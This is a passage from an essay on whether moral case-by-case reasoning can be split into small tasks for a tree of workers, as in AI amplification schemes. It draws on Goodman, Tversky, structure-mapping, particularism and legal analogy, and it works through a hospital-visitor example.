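Few people would call two cases alike just because they match on every factor in a checklist. Philosophers and psychologists have studied how people judge similarity between all kinds of things, including countries, animals and moral cases. If people judge each respect separately and then combine the answers, a tree of workers could do the same.

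### Alike in what way?

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972) that any two things are alike in countless respects, so calling them similar tells us very little. If every possible grouping of things counts as a property that its members share, then every pair shares the same number of properties. Among three cases, such as the hospital visitor, the doctor who lied about a tumour, and the passer-by who kept quiet at the roadside, each pair belongs together in two groups, the pair itself and the set of all three. With n cases, each pair shares exactly 2ⁿ⁻² such properties. The visitor's case and her five paradigms make six cases, so each pair shares 16, and no case is closer to one than to another.

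Excluding artificial groupings doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary properties cause it too. The friend and the tumour patient are both ill, indoors and lighter than a horse, and nothing about these properties in general shows that they matter less than having asked outright.

For Goodman, the word "similar" is "little more than a blank to be filled". *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) illustrates his point with an example in which Mary says that John is similar to Bill. Nobody knows what she means until she adds that both are keen chess players, and then the word "similar" seems to add nothing. If Goodman is right, workers can check each respect without judging similarity, but somebody must choose the respects first.

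No general rule makes that choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for inference by analogy. The obvious candidate, which adds support for every similarity and subtracts it for every difference, fails because many similarities are irrelevant, and which ones are relevant depends on the subject. The philosopher John Norton concludes that each analogy depends on particular facts about its subject, which people have to investigate case by case.

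### Tversky's formula

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed the best-known account of how people combine respects. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, represents each thing as a set of features and gives the similarity of a to b as

S(a,b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

Here A and B are the sets of features that a and b have. A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights of zero or more.

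Suppose the visitor's lie, "he's fine", has the features {false, asked, harm, later}: the statement is false, the listener asked outright, the truth could harm her now, and she could hear it later. The doctor's lie has {false, asked, decision, duty}. Let each feature count for 1, with θ = 1 and α = β = ½. The two lies share two features and each has two of its own, so their similarity is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The passer-by's silence has only {harm, later}. It shares both with the visitor's lie, which has two further features, so their similarity is 2 − 1 − 0 = 1, and the visitor's lie is closer to the passer-by's silence than to the doctor's lie.

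If falsehood counts for 3 instead, the similarity to the doctor's lie rises to 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and the similarity to the passer-by's silence falls to 2 − 2 − 0 = 0. The visitor's lie is now more similar to the doctor's lie than to the passer-by's silence, although the judgments about which features are present are the same. Tversky offered the formula as a description of how people judge similarity, so it doesn't specify how much a falsehood ought to count.

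The formula suits separate workers because Tversky assumes, in deriving it, that the combined effect of any two of its three parts doesn't depend on the third, and in places also that a set's prominence is the sum of the prominence of its features. He warns that the first assumption may hold under one description of the features and fail under another. Anyone who accepts holism about reasons will expect such failures in moral cases.

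For everyday objects, though, features that one group listed separately for each object predicted another group's similarity ratings well. Tversky had 48 people rate the similarity of every pair among 12 vehicles, from bus to sled. Another 40 people, who did not see those ratings, had 70 seconds per vehicle to list its features. Counting the shared and unshared features predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.72. Giving more weight to features that more people had mentioned raised the correlation to 0.87.

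A casuist could also weight moral features by how often people mention them, but this would be risky. Tversky notes that people may mention a feature often because it is easy to name, even if it has little effect on similarity. The raters were also judging overall likeness, whereas a casuist wants only the likenesses that bear on the verdict.

### When the question changes the answer

People don't always treat "more different" as the opposite of "more similar". In one of Tversky's experiments, 67% of one group said West and East Germany were more similar than Ceylon and Nepal. In another group, 70% said the two Germanies were more different than Ceylon and Nepal. Tversky argued that people knew many shared and many unshared features of the Germanies, and gave more weight to the shared ones when asked about similarity.

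This could affect casuistry, because Jonsen's version uses a question about difference and Strong's uses one about closeness. A famous, detailed case such as Debbie's might seem both very similar to a new case and very different from it. Workers answering Jonsen's question could then reach a different verdict from workers answering Strong's, even after reading the same stories.

The alternatives on offer can also change the answer. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria, and gave two groups lists that differed in one country:

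| Choice | List with Poland | List with Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 49% | 14% |
| Hungary | 36% | 60% |
| Poland | 15% | – |
| Norway | – | 26% |

Tversky explained this by how people group countries. With Poland on the list, they tend to group it with Hungary because both were communist, which leaves Austria with Sweden. With Norway on the list instead, they group it with Sweden because both are Scandinavian, which leaves Austria with Hungary. On his account, a feature becomes more prominent when people use it for grouping, so replacing one country on the list changes how similar two others seem. Across 20 such pairs of lists, the average shift was 9 percentage points.

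Another explanation is that Norway may take votes from Sweden, and Poland from Hungary, without anybody seeing Austria differently. If everyone who chose Norway would otherwise have chosen Sweden, and everyone who chose Poland would otherwise have chosen Hungary, Sweden's support would have fallen only from 49% to 40%. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, tested this by also asking people to rank all three options, so that vote-splitting could not affect the result. In their two experiments with countries, the average shifts were 7.8 and 4.4 points in first choices, but −1.2 and 1.2 in the rankings. One of their two experiments with drawings of faces still showed a clear shift, but the four experiments together gave no good evidence of one.

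This is encouraging for a scheme that divides up comparisons, since it suggests that people's view of two cases may not depend much on which other cases they see. It also suggests that the form of the question matters. Suppose ten workers choose the paradigm closest to the visitor's case, and they split evenly between the doctor's lie and the passer-by's silence. Adding a second case of justified silence could divide the five votes for silence, leaving the doctor's lie ahead even though nobody had changed their mind. Having workers compare the paradigms two at a time would avoid this.

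### How comparing brings out the respects

Medin and colleagues take Goodman's criticism seriously but think he overlooked that comparing two things helps determine the respects in which they are similar. They borrow an example from the psychologist Benny Shanon, in which several aunts inspect a newborn nephew. Each sees a different ancestor's features in his face, depending on whose face she is comparing it with.

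They also imagine someone comparing England with the United States. Thinking of English football reminds her that Americans have played in the World Cup, and when she thinks of American basketball, she guesses that the English probably play it too. Each sport starts as a feature of one country and becomes a feature of both, so a list of each country's features written in advance would have given a different result.

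A worker who reads two short stories together can make discoveries of this kind, such as that the visitor's news, like the passer-by's, can wait. The scheme then needs a check of the new feature against each of the other four paradigms. If each of the five comparisons brings out one new feature, there are 20 extra checks, which is a modest amount of work. But the worker needs both stories, because someone who read only the visitor's might never think to ask whether the news can wait.

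Medin and colleagues add that Goodman ignored how people combine several respects into one judgement. In research on how people sort things into categories, matches and mismatches seem to combine by multiplication. If three minor differences each multiply similarity by 0.9, about 73% of it remains, but a single grave difference that multiplies it by 0.1 leaves 10%. Such a rule might suit moral cases, where one difference can matter more than a dozen likenesses. The work would also be easy to divide, because separate workers could estimate the numbers and a program could multiply them. Dividing it would be difficult, though, when the right number for one difference depends on another difference.

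### Matching relations as a system

In one case, a nurse lies to a doctor to protect a patient. In another, a doctor lies to a patient to protect a nurse. Both cases contain a nurse, a doctor, a patient, a lie and an attempt to protect somebody. A worker who checked these features one at a time would find no difference between the cases, although the second sounds like a cover-up.

Structure-mapping, the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy, explains what the worker would miss. People pair things by their roles in a set of relations, whether or not the things are alike. Bach (2012), in *Analogical Cognition*, compares "salmon eat minnows" with "humans eat salmon". People match the salmon in the first statement to the humans in the second, because both do the eating, and ignore the exact match between salmon and salmon. In the hospital cases, the lying nurse corresponds to the lying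 doctor, but the patient is the one protected in the first case and the one deceived in the second. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports that once people have aligned two situations, differences between things in the same role tend to stand out.

People also prefer relations that belong to a connected system. When they compare an atom to the solar system, they keep the relation "the attraction causes the smaller body to revolve around the larger". They drop the fact that the sun is hotter than the planets, since nothing else in the comparison depends on it. How much a match contributes therefore depends on the other matches. A program based on the theory first finds many small matches, some of which conflict, and then merges them into consistent overall alignments. Separate workers could find the small matches, but they couldn't score each one without knowing which alignment it would end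 up in.

Medin and colleagues show how matches can conflict. One man wears a black and white striped shirt and red and green checked trousers. Another wears a black and white checked shirt and red and green striped trousers. Matching by colour pairs shirt with shirt, but matching by pattern pairs shirt with trousers, so it isn't clear that we can count both. Surrogate motherhood raises the same problem, because the surrogate corresponds to the babysitter in one comparison and to the prostitute in the other. Adding up the matches from both comparisons would not measure how well either one fits.

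The eight questions about the hospital visitor avoided this trouble because whoever wrote them had already assigned the roles of "the speaker" and "the listener". Separate workers could then safely answer questions such as whether the speaker gains. But a mistake in assigning the roles could make all the answers wrong.

### How hard it is to find the best alignment

Van Rooij, Evans and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, examined how much computation structure-mapping requires. If each situation has n elements, one can choose any k elements from each and pair them in k! ways, so the number of possible mappings is the sum, for k from 0 to n, of

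(n choose k)² × k!

Three elements in each situation give 34 mappings, and six give 13,327. With 18, there are more mappings than seconds since the universe began.

The best mapping is the one that preserves relatively more of the higher-order relations, such as one relation causing another. A clever method need not try every mapping to find it, but the problem is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as is generally assumed, no method can find the best mapping for every input in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the input's size.

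Van Rooij and colleagues then looked for restrictions that would make the problem manageable. It doesn't help to limit how deeply relations are nested, how many things each relation connects or how often the same relation recurs, even all at once. Limiting the number of objects does help if order matters in every relation, as it does in "lies to" but not in "and". This explains why an earlier program took longer to compare a composer with a general, where each description had six objects, than to compare an atom with the solar system, where each had two.

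Most cases in casuistry have few objects. Debbie's case has five: the doctor, Debbie, the older woman, the nurse and the morphine. There are 1,546 ways to pair five objects with five others, which a computer can try in an instant. Checking one pairing is also a small enough task for a person. The tree of 1,010,101 people in Ought's thought experiment has enough people to check each pairing separately for seven objects (130,922 pairings), but not for eight (1,441,729). The intractability is more worrying for questions of public policy, where dozens of groups may have a stake.

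Yet the best alignment by this standard may not be the morally relevant one. Suppose a patient once asked never to be told bad news. That fact may be connected to little else in his story, like the sun's heat in the comparison with the atom. A procedure that favours connected relations could therefore drop it, even though a casuist might think it decides the case.

### Could anything turn out to be relevant?

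The philosopher Jerry Fodor saw a deeper obstacle. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he remarked that everybody thinks analogy is important but "nobody knows anything about how it works". An analogy can draw on any subject, so any piece of knowledge may be relevant. The most useful comparison for the hospital visitor might come from medicine, a surprise party or a children's baseball team. People find helpful comparisons even though they can't search everything they know.

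Bach replies that research on analogy has narrowed the problem mainly to recalling a suitable case. Once two cases are side by side, aligning them involves only what the person has in mind about each. People also make recall easier by relying on superficial likeness. In an experiment that Gentner describes, people had to argue persuasively about a scenario analogous to a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when it didn't.

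This shortcut often works because things that look alike often behave alike, but it would lead a casuist towards other cases about hospital beds. Experts are better at recalling cases with the same underlying relations. Bach also mentions a proposal that many memories compete for a person's attention at once, which might explain how the brain searches so widely.

Amplification can do something similar without relying on anyone's memory, by giving each settled case to a different worker and asking whether that case bears on the new one. Checking 10,000 settled cases takes 10,000 short tasks, and workers consider a case from the baseball field as carefully as one from a hospital. The search for paradigms may therefore be easier for a tree of workers than for a single casuist.

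Fodor's worry is harder to answer when it concerns the facts of the new case. Somebody had to realise that the fishing trips with the brother mattered and write them down, because they couldn't be retrieved from a store of precedents. Tversky acknowledges this step when he says that a list of features comes from a "prior process of extraction and compilation", in which a person selects from everything they know about a thing. His formula and structure-mapping both apply only after that selection.

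### Dancy's four buildings

Dancy explains moral knowledge by comparing it to knowledge of similarity, and thinks we recognise moral reasons in much the same way as we judge how similar things are. *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* (Smith, 2006) quotes his example of two architects who have each designed a house and a block of flats. Are the two houses more similar to each other than the two blocks of flats are? To answer, one must know what the buildings are like, but Dancy says that neither this knowledge nor a full list of the similarities and differences is enough, because "some similarities are more telling than others". Deciding which are most telling takes judgement, and he thinks this judgement can give us knowledge even though there is no method for it.

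Goodman could object that the question about the buildings has no answer until somebody says what the comparison is for. A moral comparison has a clearer purpose, since the casuist wants to know whether two cases deserve the same verdict. But even a clear purpose doesn't settle how much each similarity counts. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Two philosophers could accept all these similarities and still disagree about his conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan Stebbing found it fairly plausible because it was so modest, whereas John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because we know so little about the planets.

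If there is no method, what makes one judgement of similarity better than another? Smith considers an answer from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that A looks more like B than C does if it strikes people that way. On this view, anyone who claims a likeness should withdraw the claim if nobody else can come to see it. This standard would suit amplification, since a scheme can easily ask many workers how a comparison strikes them. But Evans was writing about how things look. It is much less plausible that two cases deserve the same verdict merely because most people find them alike, since most people once saw nothing wrong in comparing a slave to property.

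The philosopher Marcello Guarini doubts that Dancy's view can explain why similarity comes in degrees. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), he treats an argument by analogy as a comparison along several dimensions. He suggests that people can try to express each dimension as a surveyable standard, one short and simple enough to take in. These standards are contributory, which means that each names something that counts for or against an act without deciding the verdict. An example might be "it is worse to lie to someone the more her decisions depend on the answer". The tumour case and the visitor's case differ greatly on this dimension, since only the tumour patient has a decision that depends on the answer.

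Dancy accepts that similarity comes in degrees, since he asks which buildings are *more* similar. Guarini challenges him to say what makes them more similar, if not their positions on dimensions that somebody could state. Dancy would reply that even a short standard may fail in an unusual case, and that people often see a likeness before they can name any dimension. Philosophers also disagree about whether analogies need a general principle behind them. Alhambra (2023) argues in *A Particularist Approach to Arguments by Analogy* that they don't.

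Guarini's proposal clearly makes the work easier to divide, because a worker given one short standard and brief accounts of two cases can say which case scores higher on it. But several such answers can't be combined into a degree of similarity unless somebody also knows how much each dimension counts, and Dancy says no list can provide that.

### What separate workers can settle

We can sometimes compare two paradigms without knowing how much each respect counts. Tversky also assumes that adding shared features or removing unshared ones never makes two things less similar. So if one paradigm matches the new case in every respect that a rival does, it is at least as close to the case as the rival, whatever the weights. The a fortiori constraint uses similar reasoning. Once somebody has read both stories and assigned the roles, separate workers can check the respects, and a program can determine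 whether either paradigm matches the case in every respect that the other does.

How often one of two paradigms is at least as close to a new case as the other in every respect depends on how many features are compared. If each feature is equally likely to be present or absent in each case, independently of the others, this happens about 57% of the time with four features, about 20% with eight, and less than 1% with 20. Real paradigms are not random collections of features, so the true figures could be quite different. But workers need a longer checklist to avoid missing something important, and a longer checklist will generally leave more comparisons undecided.

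The visitor's case is one of these. Separate workers can establish that the doctor's lie and the passer-by's silence each match it in some respect that the other does not. But to say which is closer, somebody has to decide whether the visitor's false answer matters more than the shock it would spare her friend.

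## Does choosing the relevant similarities require a principle?

A casuist could appeal to a principle to decide whether the false answer matters more than the shock. Suppose visitors may protect a patient from bad news but may never deceive her to do so. Then falsehood is the feature that counts, and the visitor's lie should be classed with the doctor's. But this is applying principles to cases, which casuistry's defenders hoped to avoid, and a particularist will expect the principle to fail in some cases. Without a principle, the casuist must simply judge that falsehood counts for more here, and nobody has shown how to divide that judgement among workers who each see part of the case.

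### What steers the comparison

Arras thinks casuists need principles of some kind. He argues that they must have norms of moral relevance, "whether implicit or explicit", to put a new case in one line of settled cases rather than another. He accuses those who deny this of believing in "immaculate perception". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, he compares casuistry to an engine and asks what steers it.

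According to the entry, Jonsen came to let principles guide moral reasoning, whereas Toulmin thought we add them after making decisions, only as reminders of what mattered. Arras favours a "theory modest" casuistry, which uses maxims and limited theories of matters such as coercion but doesn't require philosophers to agree on the foundations of ethics.

His argument shows that casuists need some sense of what matters, but not that they can put it into words. This difference is important for amplification because workers who don't already have a norm can use it only if it is written down.

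Even with a written principle, it may not be clear which facts count. Arras retells the case of a burn patient who refused treatment and asked to die. If doctors must respect a patient's choices, his request seems decisive. But the legal scholar Robert Burt suggested that the man may have been asking whether the people around him still cared about him. On that reading, doing as he said could have been a tragic mistake. A worker who had only the principle and the request would miss this, so the particularist's worry also applies to using a principle.

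Casuistry's main rival in medical ethics, principlism, has the same difficulty. Its founders, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, group moral principles under four headings: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, Beauchamp says that people have to make such principles more specific before using them. For example, doctors who do research have duties to both their present patients and future ones. One specific rule would forbid them to do research on their own patients, while another would allow it if they disclose both roles and any conflict of interest to the patients.

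A worker can easily check whether a doctor told her patients about both roles. Arras objects that making a principle specific doesn't remove the need to weigh values, because somebody has to weigh them to decide which conditions to add. That is true, but a specific principle may still help divide moral reasoning into small tasks, since one careful person can do the weighing in advance for many later cases. This doesn't help with cases the rule's author hadn't imagined.

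Beauchamp considers casuistry compatible with his principlism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds mainly differences of emphasis between the two. Most casuists now accept that principles help to justify verdicts, and principlists accept that verdicts on cases help to shape principles. But they can still disagree when a principle conflicts with the verdict on a paradigm case. A casuist like Toulmin will keep the verdict and revise the principle, whereas Beauchamp would be willing to revise either. Workers need to know which approach to follow, because they can't treat both the principle and the verdict as fixed.

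### Brewer's steps at the bedside

The legal philosopher Scott Brewer has described in much more detail how rules and cases work together in an analogy. Alexander, in *Bad Beginnings*, sets out Brewer's steps, which also work for the hospital visitor:

1. The reasoner is in doubt. The visitor's position resembles that of the passer-by, who did nothing wrong by keeping quiet, and that of the doctor, who did wrong by lying.
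2. She guesses a rule that would sort the settled cases correctly, such as "you may keep upsetting news from someone if it can safely wait". The news of the passenger's death could wait, but the patient with the tumour needed the truth to choose a treatment.
3. She tests the rule against reasons that might explain and justify it. Perhaps withholding news is wrong when it stops people acting on it, which supports the rule. But people also rely on what others tell them, and the rule as it stands would let the visitor say "he's fine".
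4. She adjusts the rule, the reasons or both until they fit together. Here she might add "provided that you say nothing false".
5. She applies the result. The visitor may change the subject, but the rule doesn't permit her to say that the dog is healthy.

Brewer calls the rule an analogy-warranting rule and the guess an abduction, which is an inference from something puzzling to a hypothesis that would explain it.

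*Exemplary Reasoning* (Brewer, 1996) uses the same approach to show how to distinguish a case. In *Mills v. Wyman*, a Massachusetts court had to decide whether the law could make a father keep his promise to repay a stranger who had cared for his dying son. Earlier judges had said that a moral obligation was enough to make a promise enforceable. The chief judge noticed that their cases all involved an obligation that had once been legally binding, such as a debt that bankruptcy had wiped out. He limited the rule to cases of that kind, so it didn't cover the father's promise.

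The visitor's case has the same form. Let F be "the speaker keeps back upsetting news for a while", G "the speaker says nothing false" and H "the speaker does nothing wrong":

- F is true of both the passer-by and a visitor who says "he's fine".
- G is true of the passer-by but not of the visitor.
- H is true of the passer-by.
- Whenever F and G are both true of a speaker, so is H.
- Therefore, the passer-by's case isn't enough to show that H is true of the visitor.

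To prove that the visitor does wrong, a casuist still needs another comparison, perhaps with the seller who lied about the crashed car.

Most of this work would divide easily into small tasks. Once somebody has proposed a rule, a separate worker can check it against each settled case. Guessing the rule is harder to assign because, as Brewer admits, it takes an "imaginative and somewhat untamed moment of rational insight". But a thousand workers could each guess a rule, and the scheme could keep only the rules that pass the checks, so no single guess has to be reliable.

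However, many rules will pass. Eight yes-or-no features give 256 possible cases, and five paradigms fix the verdict on only five of them. The other 251 could each go either way, so about 3.6 × 10⁷⁵ rules agree with every paradigm. Nearly all are absurd, but more than one is sensible. "You may keep upsetting news from someone unless you have a professional duty to her" fits the cases of the passer-by and the doctor as well as the rule about waiting does. But the two rules give different verdicts on a doctor who happens to hear that her patient's dog has died. To choose between them, people have to compare the reasons behind each. Brewer accepts that people will sometimes disagree, but thinks the need for plausible reasons still eliminates many of the candidates.

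### Is analogy a separate way of reasoning?

In *The Mystification of Common-Law Reasoning*, a chapter of their 2008 book, Alexander and Sherwin argue that judges have only two plausible ways to decide a case. They can reason about morality and the facts, as anyone might, or deduce the verdict from an authoritative rule. Their *Advanced Introduction to Legal Reasoning* defends the same view. If a rule picks out the relevant similarities, a judge can apply it without consulting the earlier case. If no rule does, her sense that two cases are alike is a moral opinion she hasn't yet defended.

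*Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (Schauer and Spellman, 2017) gives an example of the reasoning that annoys such sceptics. A California court had held that the owner of a lift owes its passengers the same high degree of care as a railway. A commentator in a law journal wrote in 1915 that the two were evidently analogous, because both have people's lives in their control. To a sceptic, the commentator had first decided that whoever controls the danger should take great care, and only then found the lift similar to a train.

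Alexander's criticism is weaker against casuistry than against legal analogy. He accepts that ordinary moral reasoning uses examples, and that a person may revise either a principle or a verdict when the two conflict. He objects to legal analogy because it makes judges treat other people's verdicts as fixed, so bad decisions can distort later ones. Casuists can reject a paradigm, but workers who each do one small task cannot, because they receive the paradigm's verdict along with the question. Dividing casuistry into small tasks therefore makes it more like the legal analogy that Alexander criticises.

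He also points out that judges know an earlier case mainly through the court's opinion, which includes the facts the court thought important. Workers would likewise read paradigms that somebody had already shortened, and that person's view of what is relevant would shape the comparison even if nobody had stated a principle.

Some decisions may come from neither a complete rule nor unaided moral judgement. Horty's reason model seems to lie in between, because once one doctor ranks a threat above secrecy, later doctors must do the same unless their case has a further factor in favour of silence. Alexander and Sherwin could call this a narrow rule with free judgement outside it. That seems fair, but casuists can use such a rule without a moral theory, which is much of what they want. The rule still doesn't determine which features belong on the list of factors.

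Schauer and Spellman agree with the sceptics that some principle must connect two analogous cases, but deny that people consciously use it. Psychological research suggests that people usually go straight from one case to the other. In a British case of 1932, a woman sued a manufacturer over a decomposed snail in her ginger beer. An expert in negligence law would quickly connect the snail with a hidden defect in a car, since neither buyer could have found the problem by looking, but a layperson probably wouldn't. The expert's advantage comes from knowing this area of law, and Schauer and Spellman find no evidence that legal training makes people better at analogies in general.

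This is awkward for a scheme that relies on written instructions. An expert might reliably choose the right similarities without being able to say how. Even if a principle underlies those choices, its existence wouldn't help anyone write it down for a worker. Researchers could try to infer the principle from the expert's verdicts, but many different rules would fit any short list of verdicts.

The answer also depends on what counts as a principle. Anyone who judges that the visitor may not say "he's fine" should give the same verdict on an exact copy of her case. Even a particularist could accept a principle that included every detail of her story, but it would cover almost no other case. Casuists and their critics disagree about whether a short principle can pick out the relevant similarities in many different cases.

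### Agreement without a shared theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks a fairly shallow principle is often enough. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he calls analogical thinking a form of casuistry and praises it for producing "incompletely theorized agreements". For example, people may agree that the law should protect endangered species, though some care about nature for its own sake and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They agree on the result and on a "low-level" reason for it, by which Sunstein means a reason that doesn't claim to come from any one large theory and is compatible with at least one of them.

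One of Sunstein's examples is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. They couldn't agree on how to rank crimes by what offenders deserve, and they lacked the evidence to set sentences by their deterrent effect. So they based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past, and gave specific reasons when they departed from those averages. A tree of workers could easily calculate such averages. But as Sunstein notes, the past sentences may have reflected ignorance or prejudice, and averaging doesn't remove a prejudice that most judges shared.

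In *Analogical Reasoning* (2021), Sunstein lists five steps in reasoning by analogy and says the hardest is to find the principle that explains why the law treats the earlier case as it does. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he advises people who disagree about an abstraction to try to agree on something more particular. For example, the visitor's friends might disagree about whether lying is always wrong, but agree that nobody should lie to a patient about something she has asked about directly and will soon find out anyway.

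But agreement doesn't make an analogy sound. Sunstein imagines officials who all agree that a ban on same-sex marriage is like a ban on marriage between uncles and nieces. Their agreement wouldn't show that the similarities are decisive, or that either ban is right. When people challenge an analogy like this, its defenders may have to appeal to the larger theories they had hoped to avoid.

Casuists can reply that principles depend on cases too. Jonsen and Toulmin point out that children learn moral ideas from particular cases, so they learn a maxim together with its clearest examples. According to *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument*, the philosopher John Wisdom made the broader claim that reasoning from case to case is more basic than deduction, because it settles how words apply. To follow the maxim "do not be cruel", somebody has to recognise cruelty. If that took a further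 principle, applying that principle would take another, and so on without end. Principlists, like casuists, must therefore at some point recognise a case for what it is without consulting a principle.

This reply removes the demand for a principle at every step, but it doesn't show that the remaining judgements are small. A worker needs only one fact about the dog to recognise that "he's fine" is false, but might need to know the history of the friendship to tell whether saying it would be cruel or kind.

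### Following, distinguishing and overruling

Common-law judges can follow an earlier decision, distinguish it from the present case or, if they have the authority, overrule it. Norbert Paulo has proposed that casuists treat paradigms similarly. They would normally follow a paradigm, but could distinguish or overrule it. This would help to answer the complaint that casuistry merely repeats conventional opinion.

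Following and distinguishing each involve the new case and one paradigm, so they seem to suit separate workers. But if every casuist may narrow a rule by adding a condition, as the judge did in *Mills v. Wyman*, the rule can end up covering too few cases to be useful. A rule that specifies two of eight yes-or-no features covers 64 of the 256 possible combinations. Each added condition halves that number, so after six more the rule covers only one. To prevent this, a scheme would have to require a good reason for each new condition, and workers would again have to judge which differences matter.

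Overruling an earlier verdict requires looking beyond a single comparison. In 1803 the British physician Thomas Percival wrote that a doctor would do a gross wrong by truthfully answering a patient's question if the answer might kill the patient. Western medical ethics has since moved strongly towards telling patients the truth, and Arras says the change came only after a long ideological struggle. A worker comparing one new case with Percival's could notice that his verdict looked wrong. But before rejecting it, somebody would have to check which other verdicts depended on it, and whether his critics had better reasons or were only following a newer convention.

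### Rules for one family of cases

Casuists could use something between a general theory and unaided judgement, namely rules of relevance that hold only within one family of cases and that anyone may propose to revise. For cases about keeping bad news from a patient, the rules might be to ask whether she needs the news to make a decision, whether it can wait and whether the speaker says anything false. The rules could also set how the answers affect the verdict. For instance, a speaker may delay news that can wait, but may not answer a direct question falsely to spare the patient a shock.

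Within this family of cases, these rules make the tasks small. A worker can answer each question from a short story, and the rule about falsehood settles the comparison that the checklist left open. Revising the rules can also take little work. Suppose the friend had made the visitor promise before the operation to tell her at once if anything happened to the dog. The rules don't cover promises, so somebody would add a question about them. If the family contained 20 settled cases, workers could recheck them all in 20 one-minute tasks. But noticing the gap takes a person who reads the new story without being limited to the existing questions.

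A particularist could easily accept the questions. Dancy allows that a feature that mattered in one case is worth checking in another. He would resist the rule that sparing a shock never excuses a false answer, because he would expect exceptions, such as when the shock would probably kill the patient. The moderate particularists Lance and Little could accept the rule for ordinary conditions. So the more a rule specifies how workers should weigh their answers, the fewer particularists will accept it.

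Casuists who accept strong particularism can still make some appeal to consistency, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says they could not. They can agree that two cases deserve the same verdict if they are alike in every relevant respect, while denying that the first case alone shows which respects are relevant. Rules for one family of cases are a fallible guide to those respects, and a particularist can treat a failed rule as a reason to look again at which ones matter.

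The largest remaining difficulty is deciding which family a case belongs to, and choosing a family also means choosing which similarities count. The visitor's lie might belong with bad news for patients, where lying is serious, or with harmless lies between friends, like the husband's denial about the surprise party. In the second family, the main question is whether the listener will later be glad that the speaker misled her.

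Workers can sometimes avoid choosing between two families of cases by applying both families' rules. The friend asked outright about her dog, so the rules about bad news forbid answering "he's fine". She probably won't be glad later that she spent a week believing he was alive, so the rule about friendly lies doesn't excuse the lie either. But this doesn't work for surrogate motherhood, because the comparisons with babysitting and prostitution may support different verdicts. Rules that hold only within each family can't be used to decide which comparison is better, so somebody has to consider both together.

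## Can a holistic comparison fit into one small task?

A single worker could consider both comparisons. Short accounts of a surrogacy contract, an agreement with a babysitter and one with a prostitute might total 900 words and take about four minutes to read. In a fifteen-minute task, that leaves eleven minutes to decide which comparison is better. The worker compares whole cases, without scoring any features. The scheme divides only the rest of the work, such as finding settled cases and checking that the accounts are accurate.

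Fitting the whole comparison into one small task is probably the best fallback for amplification, because even if the force of each feature depends on the rest of the case, the whole case may fit on one page. For example, a patient might have threatened his brother at every appointment for ten years and also go fishing with him most weekends. A worker who read only about the threats would misjudge them, but one who read both facts could easily see that the threats are probably idle.

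### The step inside one person's head

Supporters of amplification never needed to divide every step. Rafael Harth, who has analysed factored cognition at length, points out that HCH and debate each contain a step that happens inside one person's head and can't be broken up. In HCH, a person has to work out an answer from the answers to her subquestions. In debate, where two AI systems argue and a person decides who is right, the judge has to rule on the final statement. Harth therefore assesses either scheme by asking how much harder that person's task becomes as the original question gets harder. By that test, comparing two one-page stories looks manageable.

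Harth also explains that step in terms of what he calls primitives, mental operations that people perform in one go without being able to observe how. Most adults know at once that 8 × 5 is 40. They can't do 12 × 17 that way, but 10 × 17 comes to mind as a place to start, and they don't observe how that happens either. Harth uses primitives to explain expertise as well. A chess master sees that a position is promising, whereas a beginner has to work through the moves. People build such primitives from long experience, so a worker can't acquire one in fifteen minutes, and an expert can't convey one in a short written answer.

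A casuist's skill at comparing cases may well work like this. An ethicist who has advised on hundreds of requests to stop treatment might notice immediately that a new one resembles those in which the daughter, not the patient, had had enough. If so, a tree of novices might not be able to replace her, however large. It would then be better to employ experienced casuists as the scheme's workers, or to train models on their comparisons.

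But chess players learn from winning and losing, whereas an ethicist seldom finds out that her advice was wrong. Long experience could therefore make her more confident without making her more reliable. She may also be unable to explain her judgement, which leaves a supervisor little to inspect. Asking a thousand copies of her would reduce careless mistakes, but no chain of reasoning on this step of the tree would be longer than one person's.

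### A two-hundred-page file

Real cases are often too long for one small task. Suppose the medical file on the man who threatens his brother has 200 pages of 300 words each. At 240 words a minute, one person would need just over four hours to read it. The scheme therefore gives 40 workers five pages each to summarize, and another worker compares the summaries with the settled case.

One worker finds a note about a cut hand, which the patient got while fishing with his brother. She has seen none of the threats, so she writes "minor hand injury, healed". Another reports that the patient threatened his brother again. The worker who makes the comparison sees a man who has threatened his brother dozens of times, and tells the doctor to warn the brother. A good summary keeps what is relevant, but the comparison was supposed to determine that. This is close to Fodor's worry about relevance, and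 letting one worker judge holistically doesn't help, because the summaries she reads have already left out the fishing trip.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, give a way to measure this loss. They compare the score of a divided system with the best possible score and write the ratio as a product:

ρ_system = ρ_task × ρ_aggregator × ρ_model

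The first factor on the right, ρ_task, is the share of the best score that a perfect combiner could reach from perfect reports on the separate parts. The other two account for mistakes by the actual combiner and by the workers. If ρ_task is 0.6, the system can't get above 60% of the best score, however good its workers are.

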